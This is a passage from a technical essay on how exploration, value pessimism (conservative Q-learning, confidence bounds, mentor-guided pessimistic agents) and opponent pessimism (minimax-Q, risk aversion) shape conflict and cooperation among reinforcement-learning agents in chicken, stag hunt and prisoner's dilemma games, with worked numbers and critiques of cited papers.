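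Retaliation can harm the agent in a way that the standard measure also misses. Suppose an opponent yields until the agent first attacks and then attacks forever. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always yields gets 300, while one that attacks in the first round and then yields gets 4 + 99 × 1 = 103. The standard measure holds the opponent's moves fixed at one round of yielding and 99 of attacking. Always yielding would have earned 102 against those moves, so the measure shows no regret. The trial wasn't disappointing either, since the agent got 4 in that round instead of 3.

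Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, use policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. In the example, policy regret is 300 − 103 = 197. They prove that if the opponent can remember everything, then for any learning method there is a game and an opponent that make policy regret grow in proportion to time. The opponent in their proof uses what the agent did in the first episode.

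The agent can again explore without losing much if the opponent forgets past actions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithms keep policy regret to about √T over T episodes if the opponent considers only a fixed number of recent episodes, always responds by the same rule, and treats similar policies similarly. If the opponent in the chicken example responded to each attack by attacking for only one round, a trial would earn the agent 4 + 1 = 5 over two rounds instead of 6, a loss of 1.

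The opponent may also mistake an exploratory action for a fixed strategy. Suppose it believes that 10 percent of agents always attack and the rest attack only to explore, in 5 percent of rounds. After a single attack, it should put the probability that it faces a constant attacker at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 percent. In chicken, it would then do best to yield, so the misunderstanding would reward the attacker and make attacking look better than it is. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same misunderstanding could let one exploratory defection end cooperation. This argument relies on a simple model, and the theorems above don't cover how opponents interpret exploration.

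Some attacks are also irreversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to behave as well as possible in the long run, whatever their environment. Such agents must keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless near-maximal rewards can last forever, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The same reasoning applies to a devastating attack on another agent, so a designer who wants to rule out such an attack has to give up the guarantee of long-run optimality.

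### Exploring in simulation and in deployment

Most of these drawbacks disappear in simulation. A clash between two simulated agents takes only computing time, and the designer can reset the game and erase the opponent's memory. Bai and Jin also describe an algorithm that first explores to learn the game's rules and then plays one fixed strategy. Its regret over T steps grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T, which for a million steps means 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors. If all the exploration takes place in simulation, this extra regret hardly matters, and the deployed agent has no exploration bonus that could lead it to attack.

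How well the result transfers depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects the agent against any opponent, provided the simulated rules match the real ones. In chicken, the right action depends on whether the other agent has learned to attack or yield. Two agents that learned to attack in separate simulations would clash when they met, even if neither was still exploring.

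Agents that must keep learning in deployment can limit their own losses. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that an agent can keep its total expected loss relative to a chosen cautious strategy below a constant, however long the game lasts, and still learn to exploit a weak opponent at close to the best possible rate. The cautious strategy must explore enough, so it presumably has to include some attacks if attacking is an available action. The limit applies only to the agent's own losses, so a designer would have to restrict the harm to the other agent separately, for example by adding it to the reward function or by forbidding certain attacks.

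## Pessimism about one's own value estimates

Exploration bonuses lead agents to try actions they know little about. When experimenting could do serious damage or isn't possible, designers often do the opposite and deliberately lower the value estimates the agent acts on, with a larger penalty for actions that have less data. This is called value pessimism, and it should make agents less aggressive if they know least about attacks.

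### How it differs from bias correction and risk aversion

Bias correction is meant to make value estimates accurate on average, so even if it worked perfectly, about half of an agent's estimates would still be too high by chance. Value pessimism is meant to make nearly all of them too low. Taking the minimum over several critics can serve either purpose, depending on the number of critics.

Risk aversion is a dislike of variable payoffs, even when the agent knows exactly how they vary. In the game of chicken, against an opponent that attacks in 20 percent of rounds, attacking pays 2.2 on average with a standard deviation of 3.6. A risk-averse agent might subtract half the standard deviation, or 1.8, however often it has attacked before. A pessimistic agent that subtracts two standard errors subtracts 2 × 3.6/√25 = 1.44 after 25 attacks, but only 0.07 after 10,000. A pessimistic agent may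 also avoid an action that always pays the same amount, and so carries no risk, because the agent has never tried it.

### Lower confidence bounds

The simplest pessimistic estimate is a lower confidence bound, the mirror image of the upper bound that optimistic agents use:

L(a) = average payoff of a − k × σ(a)/√N(a)

Here σ(a) is the standard deviation of the action's payoffs, N(a) is the number of tries, and k sets the degree of pessimism. With k = 2 and normally distributed errors, the true value lies above the bound about 98 percent of the time. The agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

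Choosing the action with the highest lower bound (its average minus its penalty) suits agents that can't collect more data. If no average is off by more than its penalty, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most twice its penalty below its true value, so the agent loses at most that much. The agent therefore needs good data only on the best action, while an agent that picks the highest average also needs good data on every bad action that might look good by luck.

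In an earlier example, attacking was worth −0.2 and yielding 0, and 34 percent of agents wrongly preferred attacking after four tries. Subtracting two standard errors (1 point here) from the estimated value of attacking reduces this to 0.8 percent. But if attacking were worth +0.2, about 95 percent of agents would wrongly yield, compared with 34 percent without the penalty. Pessimism therefore strengthens the hot stove effect, because an agent that yields while still learning would collect no more data on attacking, and the penalty would never shrink.

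### Conservative Q-learning

An agent that uses a neural network rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so it can't easily count how often it has tried each action there. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed a penalty that needs no counts. They designed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset that other agents or people collected.

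Offline learning needs such a penalty because the target may include the value of an action missing from the data, and the agent can't try that action to correct an overestimate. Errors also tend to be largest for unfamiliar actions, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Conservative Q-learning adds this term to the usual squared error that training minimizes:

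α × [ average Q over the actions the agent would choose − average Q over the actions in the data ]

Minimizing it lowers the values of actions the agent favors and raises the values of actions the data contain. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. When values are stored in a table, one can calculate the result of an update exactly:

Q(s, a) = target − α × ( π(a)/d(a) − 1 )

where π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a, and d(a) is that action's share of the data in the same state. Suppose 10 percent of the recorded actions are attacks and 90 percent are yields, and the agent currently picks each half the time. The update lowers the value of attacking by α × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 4α and raises the value of yielding by 0.44α. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the estimate falls by 1.78α.

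Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the agent's behavior is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high if that action is common in the data. A stricter version without the second average keeps every action's estimate below its true value, but it lowers the estimates more than necessary. They also proved that the agent should do at most slightly worse than whoever collected the data. The bounds on the estimates hold for tables and some function approximators, but there is no full proof for deep networks.

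They compared estimates with actual returns for a simulated hopping robot:

| Method | Error, medium and expert data | Error, mixed data | Error, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| Stricter version | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| Minimum of 20 networks | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

Even a minimum over 20 networks didn't prevent enormous overestimates, probably because the networks made similar guesses about actions none of them had seen.

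The penalty helped most when data were scarce. When trained on 1 percent of an earlier agent's recorded experience, conservative Q-learning outscored both comparison methods in each of five Atari games. In Q*bert it scored 14,012, while the better of the other two scored 384. With 10 percent of the experience, one of the comparison methods scored higher than conservative Q-learning in two of the five games.

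### When the penalty is too strong

The right penalty strength is hard to find. Kim and Oh (2026) note in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the performance of conservative Q-learning depends heavily on α, the weight of its penalty. Their variant learns from recorded sequences of several steps instead of single steps. This moves the estimates toward the value of the behavior in the data, so a mild penalty is enough to prevent overestimation. The variant outperformed single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks and worked over a wide range of α.

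Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pull each estimate toward the value of the behavior in the data, using an adjustable weight to set the strength of the correction. On two datasets from a simulated walking robot, the error fell as they raised the weight from zero, then rose when the weight became too large. They suggest that strong corrections turned overestimates into underestimates. This is plausible, but they reported only the absolute size of the error, not its direction.

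They also argue that a penalty can't always distinguish an unreliable action from a good one that is rare in the data. In a neural network, the penalty can also lower the values of similar actions, and bootstrapping then carries the low values back to earlier states. This could make an agent undervalue a rarely tried peace offer as well as a rarely tried attack.

With several agents, the penalty can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each member of a team always chooses an action that makes up half of its data. For one agent, conservative Q-learning lowers the value of this choice by α × (1/0.5 − 1) = α. Now suppose the designer treats a team of five as a single agent. If the members acted independently in the data, their joint action makes up only 1/32 of it, and the penalty is 31α. For ten members it is 1,023α.

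*Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by varying one member's action at a time, taking the others' actions from the data, and averaging the resulting penalties. In the example, the penalty stays at α for any team size. On a StarCraft map with five units against six, with data from expert play, this method won 84 percent of battles and the joint penalty won 1 percent, but copying the recorded actions won 82 percent.

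Adding agents can cause difficulty even without a joint penalty. In *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave each agent its own critic and penalty in a task where the agents had to spread out over several landmarks without colliding. The advantage of conservative Q-learning over the recorded behavior still shrank sharply as the number of agents rose from one to five. They found that agents got stuck on actions that were only locally best, and that a single badly placed agent could spoil the result for all. In a version of the task that didn't require cooperation, adding agents did no harm.

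### Planning for the worst plausible world

Instead of lowering the value of each action separately, an agent can be pessimistic about how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent of this kind. It has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what will follow from any sequence of actions, and it updates their probabilities as it observes more. It then chooses an action as follows:

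1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a threshold β, such as 95 percent.
2. It calculates the expected reward of every possible plan under each of these models, and rates each plan by its worst result.
3. It finds the plan with the best rating.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what following the mentor would be worth. If this exceeds the rating of its own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a rating of zero.

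The mentor can be a person or a program that the designer already trusts. Without a mentor, the agent might never learn about better options, because pessimism discourages exploration.

Suppose the agent plays one round of chicken and assigns a 95 percent probability to a model in which the opponent always yields, and 5 percent to one in which the opponent detects an attack and strikes back. Attacking is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 5 = 3.55 on average and yielding is worth 3, so an ordinary agent attacks. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only the more probable model and also attacks. With β = 0.99, it keeps both models, rates attacking at its worst-case value of −5, and yields. It assumes only that any model it can't yet rule out might be true, not that opponents are hostile.

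Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor takes the action that causes it. The designer doesn't have to name the event in advance.

The proof imagines a copy of the true world-model that differs in one respect: after the event, all rewards are zero forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the original. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy and rates any plan that would immediately cause the event at zero. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

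(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the copy's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this limit at 1 percent requires β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start raises w, so less extreme pessimism is then enough. The agent is a theoretical ideal, because computing its choices is infeasible unless the collection of models is very simple.

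### The penalty in the three games

The three games show how a lower confidence bound affects conflict. Suppose each agent has tried each of its actions 25 times and subtracts two standard errors from its estimate of each action's value. If the other agent's choice changes an action's payoff by D points, and the other agent attacks (or defects, or hunts hare) with probability p, the payoff has a standard deviation of D × s, where s = √(p × (1 − p)). The penalty is therefore 2 × D × s/√25 = 0.4 × D × s.

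| Game and action | Spread D | Penalty | Penalty if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: attack | 9 | 3.6s | 1.44 |
| Chicken: yield | 2 | 0.8s | 0.32 |
| Stag hunt: stag | 4 | 1.6s | 0.64 |
| Stag hunt: hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 1.2s | 0.48 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 4 | 1.6s | 0.64 |

**Chicken.** The penalty falls mostly on attacking. As in the earlier equilibrium calculation, the agents must rate both actions equally:

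4 − 9p − 3.6s = 3 − 2p − 0.8s, or 1 − 7p = 2.8s

The solution is p = 0.053, which gives s = 0.224. Each agent then rates attacking at 3.52 − 0.81 = 2.71 and yielding at 2.89 − 0.18 = 2.71. The attack rate falls from about 14 percent to about 5 percent, and clashes fall from 2 percent of rounds to 0.3 percent. Each agent's average payoff rises from 2.71 to 2.93.

The effect fades as data accumulate. After 100 tries of each action, the equilibrium attack rate is about 9 percent, and after 400 it is 11 percent.

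The calculation assumes that the averages are accurate and that the agents know the standard deviations. If they had to estimate these from their own experience, they could miss rare clashes. About a quarter of agents would see no clash in 25 attacks against an opponent that attacks 5 percent of the time. For them, every attack would have yielded 4, so the measured standard deviation and the penalty would both be 0. A designer can prevent this by basing the penalty on the range of possible payoffs.

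In the stag hunt, the whole penalty falls on the cooperative action. An agent with accurate values hunts stag if the other agent hunts stag more than 50 percent of the time. With the penalty, the condition becomes 4 × (1 − p) − 1.6s > 2, which raises that threshold to 69 percent. If the other agent hunts stag 60 percent of the time, stag is worth 2.4 but rated at 2.4 − 0.78 = 1.62, so the pessimistic agent hunts hare. If both agents do this, each gets 2 instead of 4.

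In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is worth at least 1 point more than cooperating. The penalties differ by 0.4s, which is never more than 0.2, so the agent still defects. Only a very uneven record of past choices could change this. If the other agent cooperates half the time and the agent has cooperated 25 times, the agent would switch to cooperating only if it had defected three times or fewer. In Schaefer's simulations of repeated games, where cooperation can be the better choice, pessimistic starting values lowered cooperation.

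### The penalty follows scarcity, not hostility

The main objection to using value pessimism to discourage conflict is that the penalty depends on the agent's data. In the conservative Q-learning example, attacks made up 10 percent of the data and the update lowered the value of attacking by 4α. If the agent instead trains mostly on records of fighting, with attacks making up 90 percent of the data, yielding is the unfamiliar action, so the same formula lowers its value by 4α and raises the value of attacking.

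In an extreme case, pessimism can make an agent keep choosing a much worse action. Suppose an agent has records of 100 rounds of chicken in which it always attacked, and the opponent attacked in 80 of them. Attacking averaged −3.2, and its lower bound is −3.2 − 2 × 3.6/10 = −3.92. The agent has no record of yielding and knows only that no payoff is below −5, so it rates yielding at −5. It therefore keeps attacking and loses an average of 3.2 per round, although yielding would earn 1.4.

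When the agent has records of both actions, pessimism favors attacking in chicken only if the data contain far more attacks than yields, because the payoff from attacking varies much more. The two penalties are equal when 9/√(number of attacks) = 2/√(number of yields), or at about 20 attacks for each yield. With 400 attacks and 4 yields, the equilibrium attack rate is 21 percent instead of 14, and clashes double to about 4 percent of rounds. If the payoffs from both actions varied equally, any surplus of attacks in the data would make pessimism favor attacking.

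Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has the same weakness. It covers any event without precedent, so it applies to a first truce as much as to a first attack. Once an attack has occurred, the guarantee no longer rules out further attacks.

The mentor is a partial remedy. Cohen and Hutter also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take. An agent whose mentor never attacks should therefore never attack either, but there is no such protection if the mentor attacks even occasionally. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice as much reward as the other. In the long run, the agent takes the higher-reward action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. If attacks yielded high reward, an agent might similarly attack more often than its mentor.

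### When value pessimism should reduce conflict

Value pessimism should reduce conflict when the agent is less certain about the value of attacking than about the value of its peaceful options, and when the difference between the uncertainty penalties exceeds any true advantage of attacking. The first condition usually holds in chicken if the data contain enough yielding, but it fails in the stag hunt. The second fails where attacking is clearly better, and also once a pair of agents has settled into fixed roles. An agent that always attacks an opponent that always yields gets 4 every time, so the standard error of its estimate for attacking is zero and pessimism doesn't lower that estimate.

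When agents meet at random to play chicken and can't tell who is pessimistic, pessimism makes clashes rarer only if more than 6/7 of the agents are pessimistic. At an average attack rate of 1/7, attacking and yielding both earn 2.71 per round on average, so agents with accurate values are indifferent between them. Pessimistic agents that have tried each action 25 times value attacking at 1.45 and yielding at 2.43, so they always yield. If half the population is pessimistic, the other half can attack twice as often, in 2/7 of rounds, and the clash rate stays at 2 percent. As long as no more than 6/7 of the agents are pessimistic, the others attack enough to keep the average attack rate at 1/7, and everyone still averages 2.71 per round.

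The experiments described above don't test these predictions, though other studies may have. Kumar and colleagues trained single agents, and Shao and colleagues trained teams that shared every reward. The closest result comes from a task in which Shao and colleagues' agents chased prey. Predators trained on data from random play scored 78.5 with the milder per-agent penalty and 25.2 with the joint penalty, on a scale where random play scores 0 and expert play scores 100. These scores don't show whether the stronger penalty made the predators chase less or chase less effectively.

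Researchers could directly test whether the penalty is larger for actions that are rarer in the data by training agents offline in Gathering, an apple-collecting game in which agents can temporarily remove a rival by firing at it. They would prepare datasets of equal size in which agents fire often or rarely, train new agents on each with several penalty strengths, and count how often the new agents fire when they play each other. If so, a stronger penalty should reduce firing in agents trained on data where firing is rare and increase it in agents trained on data where firing is common.

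## Pessimism about what other agents will do

An agent with opponent pessimism acts as if other agents will choose what is bad for it. Value pessimism fades as the agent collects data and its averages become more accurate, but opponent pessimism need not, because the agent may still have reason to worry about what its opponent will do next.

In the game of chicken, if the opponent attacks in 10 percent of rounds, attacking has a slightly higher expected value than yielding (3.1 versus 2.8). An agent that assumes the opponent will certainly attack compares −5 for attacking with 1 for yielding, so it yields no matter how many rounds it has seen in which the opponent didn't attack.

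### An imagined adversary close to the real opponent

Opponent pessimism can be milder than this. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, describe an agent that imagines an adversary. The adversary picks the other agent's strategy to hurt the agent, but pays a penalty for departing from the strategy the other agent really uses. With a common choice of penalty, the agent's cautious value for an action is

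−(1/τ) × log( average of exp(−τ × payoff) )

The average is over the other agent's actual actions, and τ sets the degree of caution. The cautious value approaches the ordinary average payoff as τ approaches zero, and the worst payoff as τ grows.

Against the opponent that attacks 10 percent of the time, an agent with τ = 0.1 assumes the opponent will attack 21 percent of the time if the agent attacks and 12 percent if the agent yields. After accounting for the adversary's penalty, attacking is worth 2.64 and yielding is worth 2.78, so the agent yields. With τ = 1, attacking is worth −2.70 and yielding is worth 2.51.

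The formula depends only on how the payoff varies with the other agent's choice. An agent that plans against this adversary therefore behaves exactly like one that avoids variable payoffs, so this kind of opponent pessimism is a form of risk aversion. It also takes more account of evidence than the worst-case rule does, because if the opponent's strategy never includes attacking, the penalty for adding attacks is infinite and the agent isn't cautious at all.

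If all agents are cautious in this way and also choose imprecisely, taking better actions more often but not always, a set of strategies that none of them would then change is called a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues proposed it partly because Nash equilibria can be too hard to compute. They proved that if agents are cautious and imprecise enough, standard learning methods can find such an equilibrium in any game with finitely many actions, whatever the payoffs. Levels of caution and imprecision in this range also reproduced people's average play in 13 laboratory games. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) adds a form of Q-learning that provably converges to such an equilibrium in two-player games with many states, whereas ordinary independent Q-learning has no comparable guarantee.

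*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of risk. Environment risk comes from chance, such as which state follows a given pair of actions. Policy risk comes from the other agents' choices. Both differ from the uncertainty caused by a lack of data. The paper treats the two risks separately because the environment's probabilities stay fixed, while other agents change their strategies as they learn. A designer can therefore make an agent averse to policy risk but neutral to environment risk.

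### Four combinations of pessimism

An agent can have either kind of pessimism without the other. In the table, the opponent in chicken attacks 10 percent of the time, and the partner in the stag hunt hunts stag 60 percent of the time. An agent with high value pessimism subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, and an agent with high opponent pessimism assumes the other agent will make the choice that is worst for it. The agent has tried each of its actions either 25 or 2,500 times.

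| Value pessimism | Opponent pessimism | Chicken, 25 tries | Chicken, 2,500 tries | Stag hunt, 25 tries | Stag hunt, 2,500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Attack | Attack | Stag | Stag |
| High | Low | Yield | Attack | Hare | Stag |
| Low | High | Yield | Yield | Hare | Hare |
| High | High | Yield | Yield | Hare | Hare |

The two kinds of pessimism lead to the same choices when the agent has little data, but value pessimism stops mattering as data accumulates. After 25 tries, a value-pessimistic agent rates attacking at 2.02 and yielding at 2.56. After 2,500 tries, it rates attacking at 2.99 and yielding at 2.78.

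The last two rows differ only when data are missing. The agent in the earlier example has always attacked, and its only information about yielding is that the reward is between −5 and 4. If it has both kinds of pessimism, it rates both actions at −5 and has no reason to stop attacking. If it is pessimistic only about the opponent and uses the midpoint of the range for yielding, it rates attacking at −5 and yielding at −0.5, so it yields.

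Gonzales and colleagues' algorithm combines pessimism about opponents with optimism about its own estimates. It adds an exploration bonus to values it has little data on, then computes cautious strategies from the results. An agent using this algorithm would try yielding because it has so little data on it.

### Treating the other agent as a foe or a friend

Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) introduced minimax-Q, a form of Q-learning for zero-sum games. The agent stores a value Q(s, a, o) for each state s, each action a of its own and each action o of its opponent. In place of the maximum in the Q-learning target, minimax-Q uses

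V(s) = max over strategies π of [ min over o of Σ_a π(a) × Q(s, a, o) ]

A strategy π gives each action a probability. The agent picks the strategy with the highest worst-case average payoff, which may mean choosing actions at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can always beat a fixed choice, but playing each action with probability 1/3 guarantees an average payoff of 0.

Littman tested the method in a simple soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained two agents with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning for a million steps each, against either a random opponent or another learner of the same kind. He then froze each agent and trained a new Q-learning challenger to beat it.

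| Training | Games won against a hand-built program | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, other learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, other learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The agent that did best against the hand-built program never beat its own challenger. Littman attributes this largely to Q-learning finding fixed strategies, since every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defense. Minimax-Q's advantage therefore comes from its ability to randomize as well as from its pessimism. With enough training, minimax-Q should have broken even against any challenger.

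When the game isn't zero-sum, the other agent may not be trying to hurt the learner. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) proposed a method in which the designer labels each other agent a friend or a foe. The learner uses the minimax value for a foe. If the other agent is a friend, the learner assumes it will choose whatever is best for the learner, and so uses the highest value over all pairs of actions.

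Suppose an agent can either end the game and receive 4, or receive 2 now and then play one round of chicken. The discount factor is 0.9.

- **Foe:** If the agent attacks with probability x, it gets 1 − 6x on average against an attacker and 3 + x against an opponent that yields. The worst case is best at x = 0, where it is 1. Playing on is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, so the agent ends the game.
- **Friend:** The best pair of actions is to attack while the other yields, which pays 4. Playing on is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so the agent plays on and attacks.
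- **Accurate values:** If the opponent attacks 10 percent of the time, the round is worth 3.1 and playing on is worth 4.79. The agent plays on and attacks.

Pessimism can therefore make an agent avoid an encounter, because bootstrapping carries the low value back to earlier decisions. Treating the other agent as a friend is even more dangerous in chicken. If two agents do this, each expects the other to yield, so both attack and lose 5 each.

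In the stag hunt, the labels have the opposite effect on payoffs. Two agents that treat each other as friends hunt stag and get 4 each, while two that treat each other as foes hunt hare and get 2 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the designer can't infer from convergence which label was right. In chicken, neither label leads two such agents to an equilibrium.

Two minimax agents do well together in chicken. Both yield and get 3, slightly more than the 2.71 that agents with accurate values average at the symmetric equilibrium. But an opponent that learns that a minimax agent always yields can attack every time, which gives the minimax agent 1 and the attacker 4.

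### When the worst case favors striking first

A worst-case view can also make an agent aggressive if waiting is the more dangerous choice. Consider two agents that can each disable the other:

| Action | Payoff if the other waits | Payoff if the other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | −6 |
| Strike | 1 | −2 |

If the other agent strikes 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.1 and striking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. An agent with accurate values waits, as it would whenever the other struck less than a third of the time. A minimax agent compares the worst outcomes, −6 for waiting and −2 for striking, and strikes. If both agents reason this way, each gets −2 instead of the 3 it would get by both waiting.

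Mild pessimism is enough to cause this. With the imagined adversary described above, an agent facing a 10 percent risk strikes once τ exceeds about 0.25. Once both agents have started to strike, their fears are accurate, because each sees the other strike every time. Even an agent without pessimism would then keep striking, since it would lose 6 by waiting but only 2 by striking.

This game has the structure of the stag hunt, with striking in place of hunting hare, except that striking harms the other agent directly, while hunting hare only leaves it without a partner. A pessimistic agent avoids the action with the worse worst case. That action is attacking in chicken but waiting in this game, so pessimism prevents attacks in chicken and provokes them here. Designers would need to know which kind of situation their agents will face before using pessimism to reduce conflict.

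### Cautious agents in a simulated stag hunt

Gonzales and colleagues tested different degrees of caution in a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid. Two agents pick up stag or hare tokens and then meet to receive payoffs of 4, 2 or 0, as in the stag hunt above. Hare tokens lie near the starting points and stag tokens in the corners. After each meeting the agents start again, so they can meet several times in a 75-step episode.

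After 5,000 training episodes, the less risk-averse agents hunted stag and had team returns near 60, while the more risk-averse agents hunted hare and had team returns near 20. If the team return is the sum of both agents' payoffs, 60 corresponds to about 7.5 stag hunts per episode and 20 to five hare hunts. The more risk-averse agents may therefore have both met less often and received less each time they met.

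Gonzales and colleagues describe agents with low τ as more risk-averse, but by the paper's definition, a higher τ means more caution. The description is probably right, and the experiments may have used the inverse of τ. Agents with τ of 0.5 or more hunted stag, while agents with τ of 0.05 or less hunted hare. By the definition, agents with τ near zero should have behaved like agents without any risk aversion, which also learned to hunt stag.

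The researchers then replaced some of the partner's moves with a fixed one, such as a step in the same direction each time. As these disruptions became more frequent, the cautious agents kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply. But these changes are relative to what each agent earned with an undisturbed partner, and an agent that keeps all of a return of 20 still earns less than one that keeps half of 60. Each setting's result also came from a single training run.

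Caution worked better in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup in a shared kitchen. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return when the partner made the fixed move 30 percent of the time, while agents without risk aversion kept less than 40 percent. The risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much reward as their partners when paired with unfamiliar agents that had learned by computing Nash equilibria. Both agents receive the same reward for a delivery, so this gap must come from rewards for smaller steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and doesn't show that the pair delivered more soup.

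### How risk aversion raises the trust needed to cooperate

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, explain why caution leads agents to hunt hare. Let C be the payoff when both agents hunt stag, L the payoff for hunting stag alone, H the payoff for hare, and Δ = C − L the spread of the stag payoffs. An agent that maximizes its average payoff hunts stag if its partner does so with a probability of at least

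p* = (H − L)/Δ

Now suppose the agent subtracts β standard deviations from the average payoff of each action. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the payoff of stag has a standard deviation of Δ × √(q × (1 − q)), while the payoff of hare doesn't vary. The two actions are equally attractive when

L + qΔ − β × Δ × √(q × (1 − q)) = H

Subtracting L and dividing by Δ gives

q − β × √(q × (1 − q)) = p*

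For small β, the new threshold is therefore about p* + β × √(p* × (1 − p*)). The exact solution is

q = [ 2p* + β² + β × √(β² + 4p* × (1 − p*)) ] / [ 2 × (1 + β²) ]

The paper's printed formula divides the added term by Δ, which doesn't follow from the penalty the paper states. Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies the averages and standard deviations by 10, so it can't change the agent's choice. But under the printed formula, it would shrink the increase in the threshold to a tenth of its size.

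The mistake in the printed formula makes the effect look too small. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, p* is 50 percent. With β = 0.5, the printed formula gives a threshold of 56 percent, but the exact threshold is 72 percent. With β = 0.4, the exact threshold is 69 percent, the same as for a value-pessimistic agent that has tried each action 25 times. The value-pessimistic agent's threshold falls as data accumulate, but this one does not.

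The paper also applies its theory to a game it calls Chicken. Its formulas assign a payoff of 4 to mutual cooperation, 2 to defecting whatever the partner does, and −1 to cooperating alone. The best reply to a cooperator is then to cooperate, so the game is a stag hunt. In true chicken, the best reply to an opponent that yields is to attack, and risk aversion makes agents less aggressive. With β = 0.4, risk aversion lowers the equilibrium attack rate as much as value pessimism does after 25 tries of each action.

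### Dampening updates instead of values

Ganguly and colleagues want agents to keep cooperating when a partner is erratic. Near the threshold, hunting stag and hunting hare give almost the same average reward, so chance strongly affects what the agent learns. A few rounds of exploration by the partner can make the agent cooperate less. If the partner responds in the same way, both may end up hunting hare.

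Their remedy leaves the payoffs alone and makes the agent learn less from stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag and multiplies each policy gradient update after a stag hunt by

1/(1 + β × p̂ × (1 − p̂))

The factor leaves updates after hunting hare unchanged. With β = 1, it is 0.8 for a partner that hunts stag half the time and 0.92 for one that hunts stag 90 percent of the time.

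Whether this helps cooperation depends on what the agent has been earning. Policy gradient methods compare each reward with a baseline b, here the average of recent rewards. Dampening changes the average payoff that stag needs from H to

H − (b − H) × β × p̂ × (1 − p̂)

With H = 2, β = 1, p̂ = 0.5 and payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, the threshold depends on b. If the agent has been cooperating successfully and b is 3.5, stag needs to average only 1.63, which lowers the threshold from 50 to about 41 percent. Both actions then return less than b on average, but the agent discounts the shortfall from stag. If b has already dropped to 1, stag needs to average 2.25 and the threshold rises to 56 percent. The method should therefore protect established cooperation better than it restores lost cooperation. The paper's theorem leaves out this dependence on the baseline. Two of its three predicted thresholds,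 58 and 45 percent, also don't match its formula, which gives 68 and 55 percent.

In the main experiment, agents with β = 1 learned to hunt stag consistently over 3,000 episodes. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, did so about 63 percent of the time. Agents with β = −1, which amplifies updates after stag hunts, mostly hunted hare. The opponent played randomly varying strategies and did not learn, so the experiment did not test the mutual learning that motivates the method.

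The paper's labels are also inconsistent, since it defines positive β as risk-averse but calls the successful agents with β = 1 risk-seeking. In a separate test where 40 percent of the partner's behavior was noise, agents labeled risk-averse, with β of 1 or 2, cooperated only about half the time, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90 percent. This result fits the argument about risk aversion over payoffs, but the conflicting labels make it weak evidence.

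### Optimism about partners

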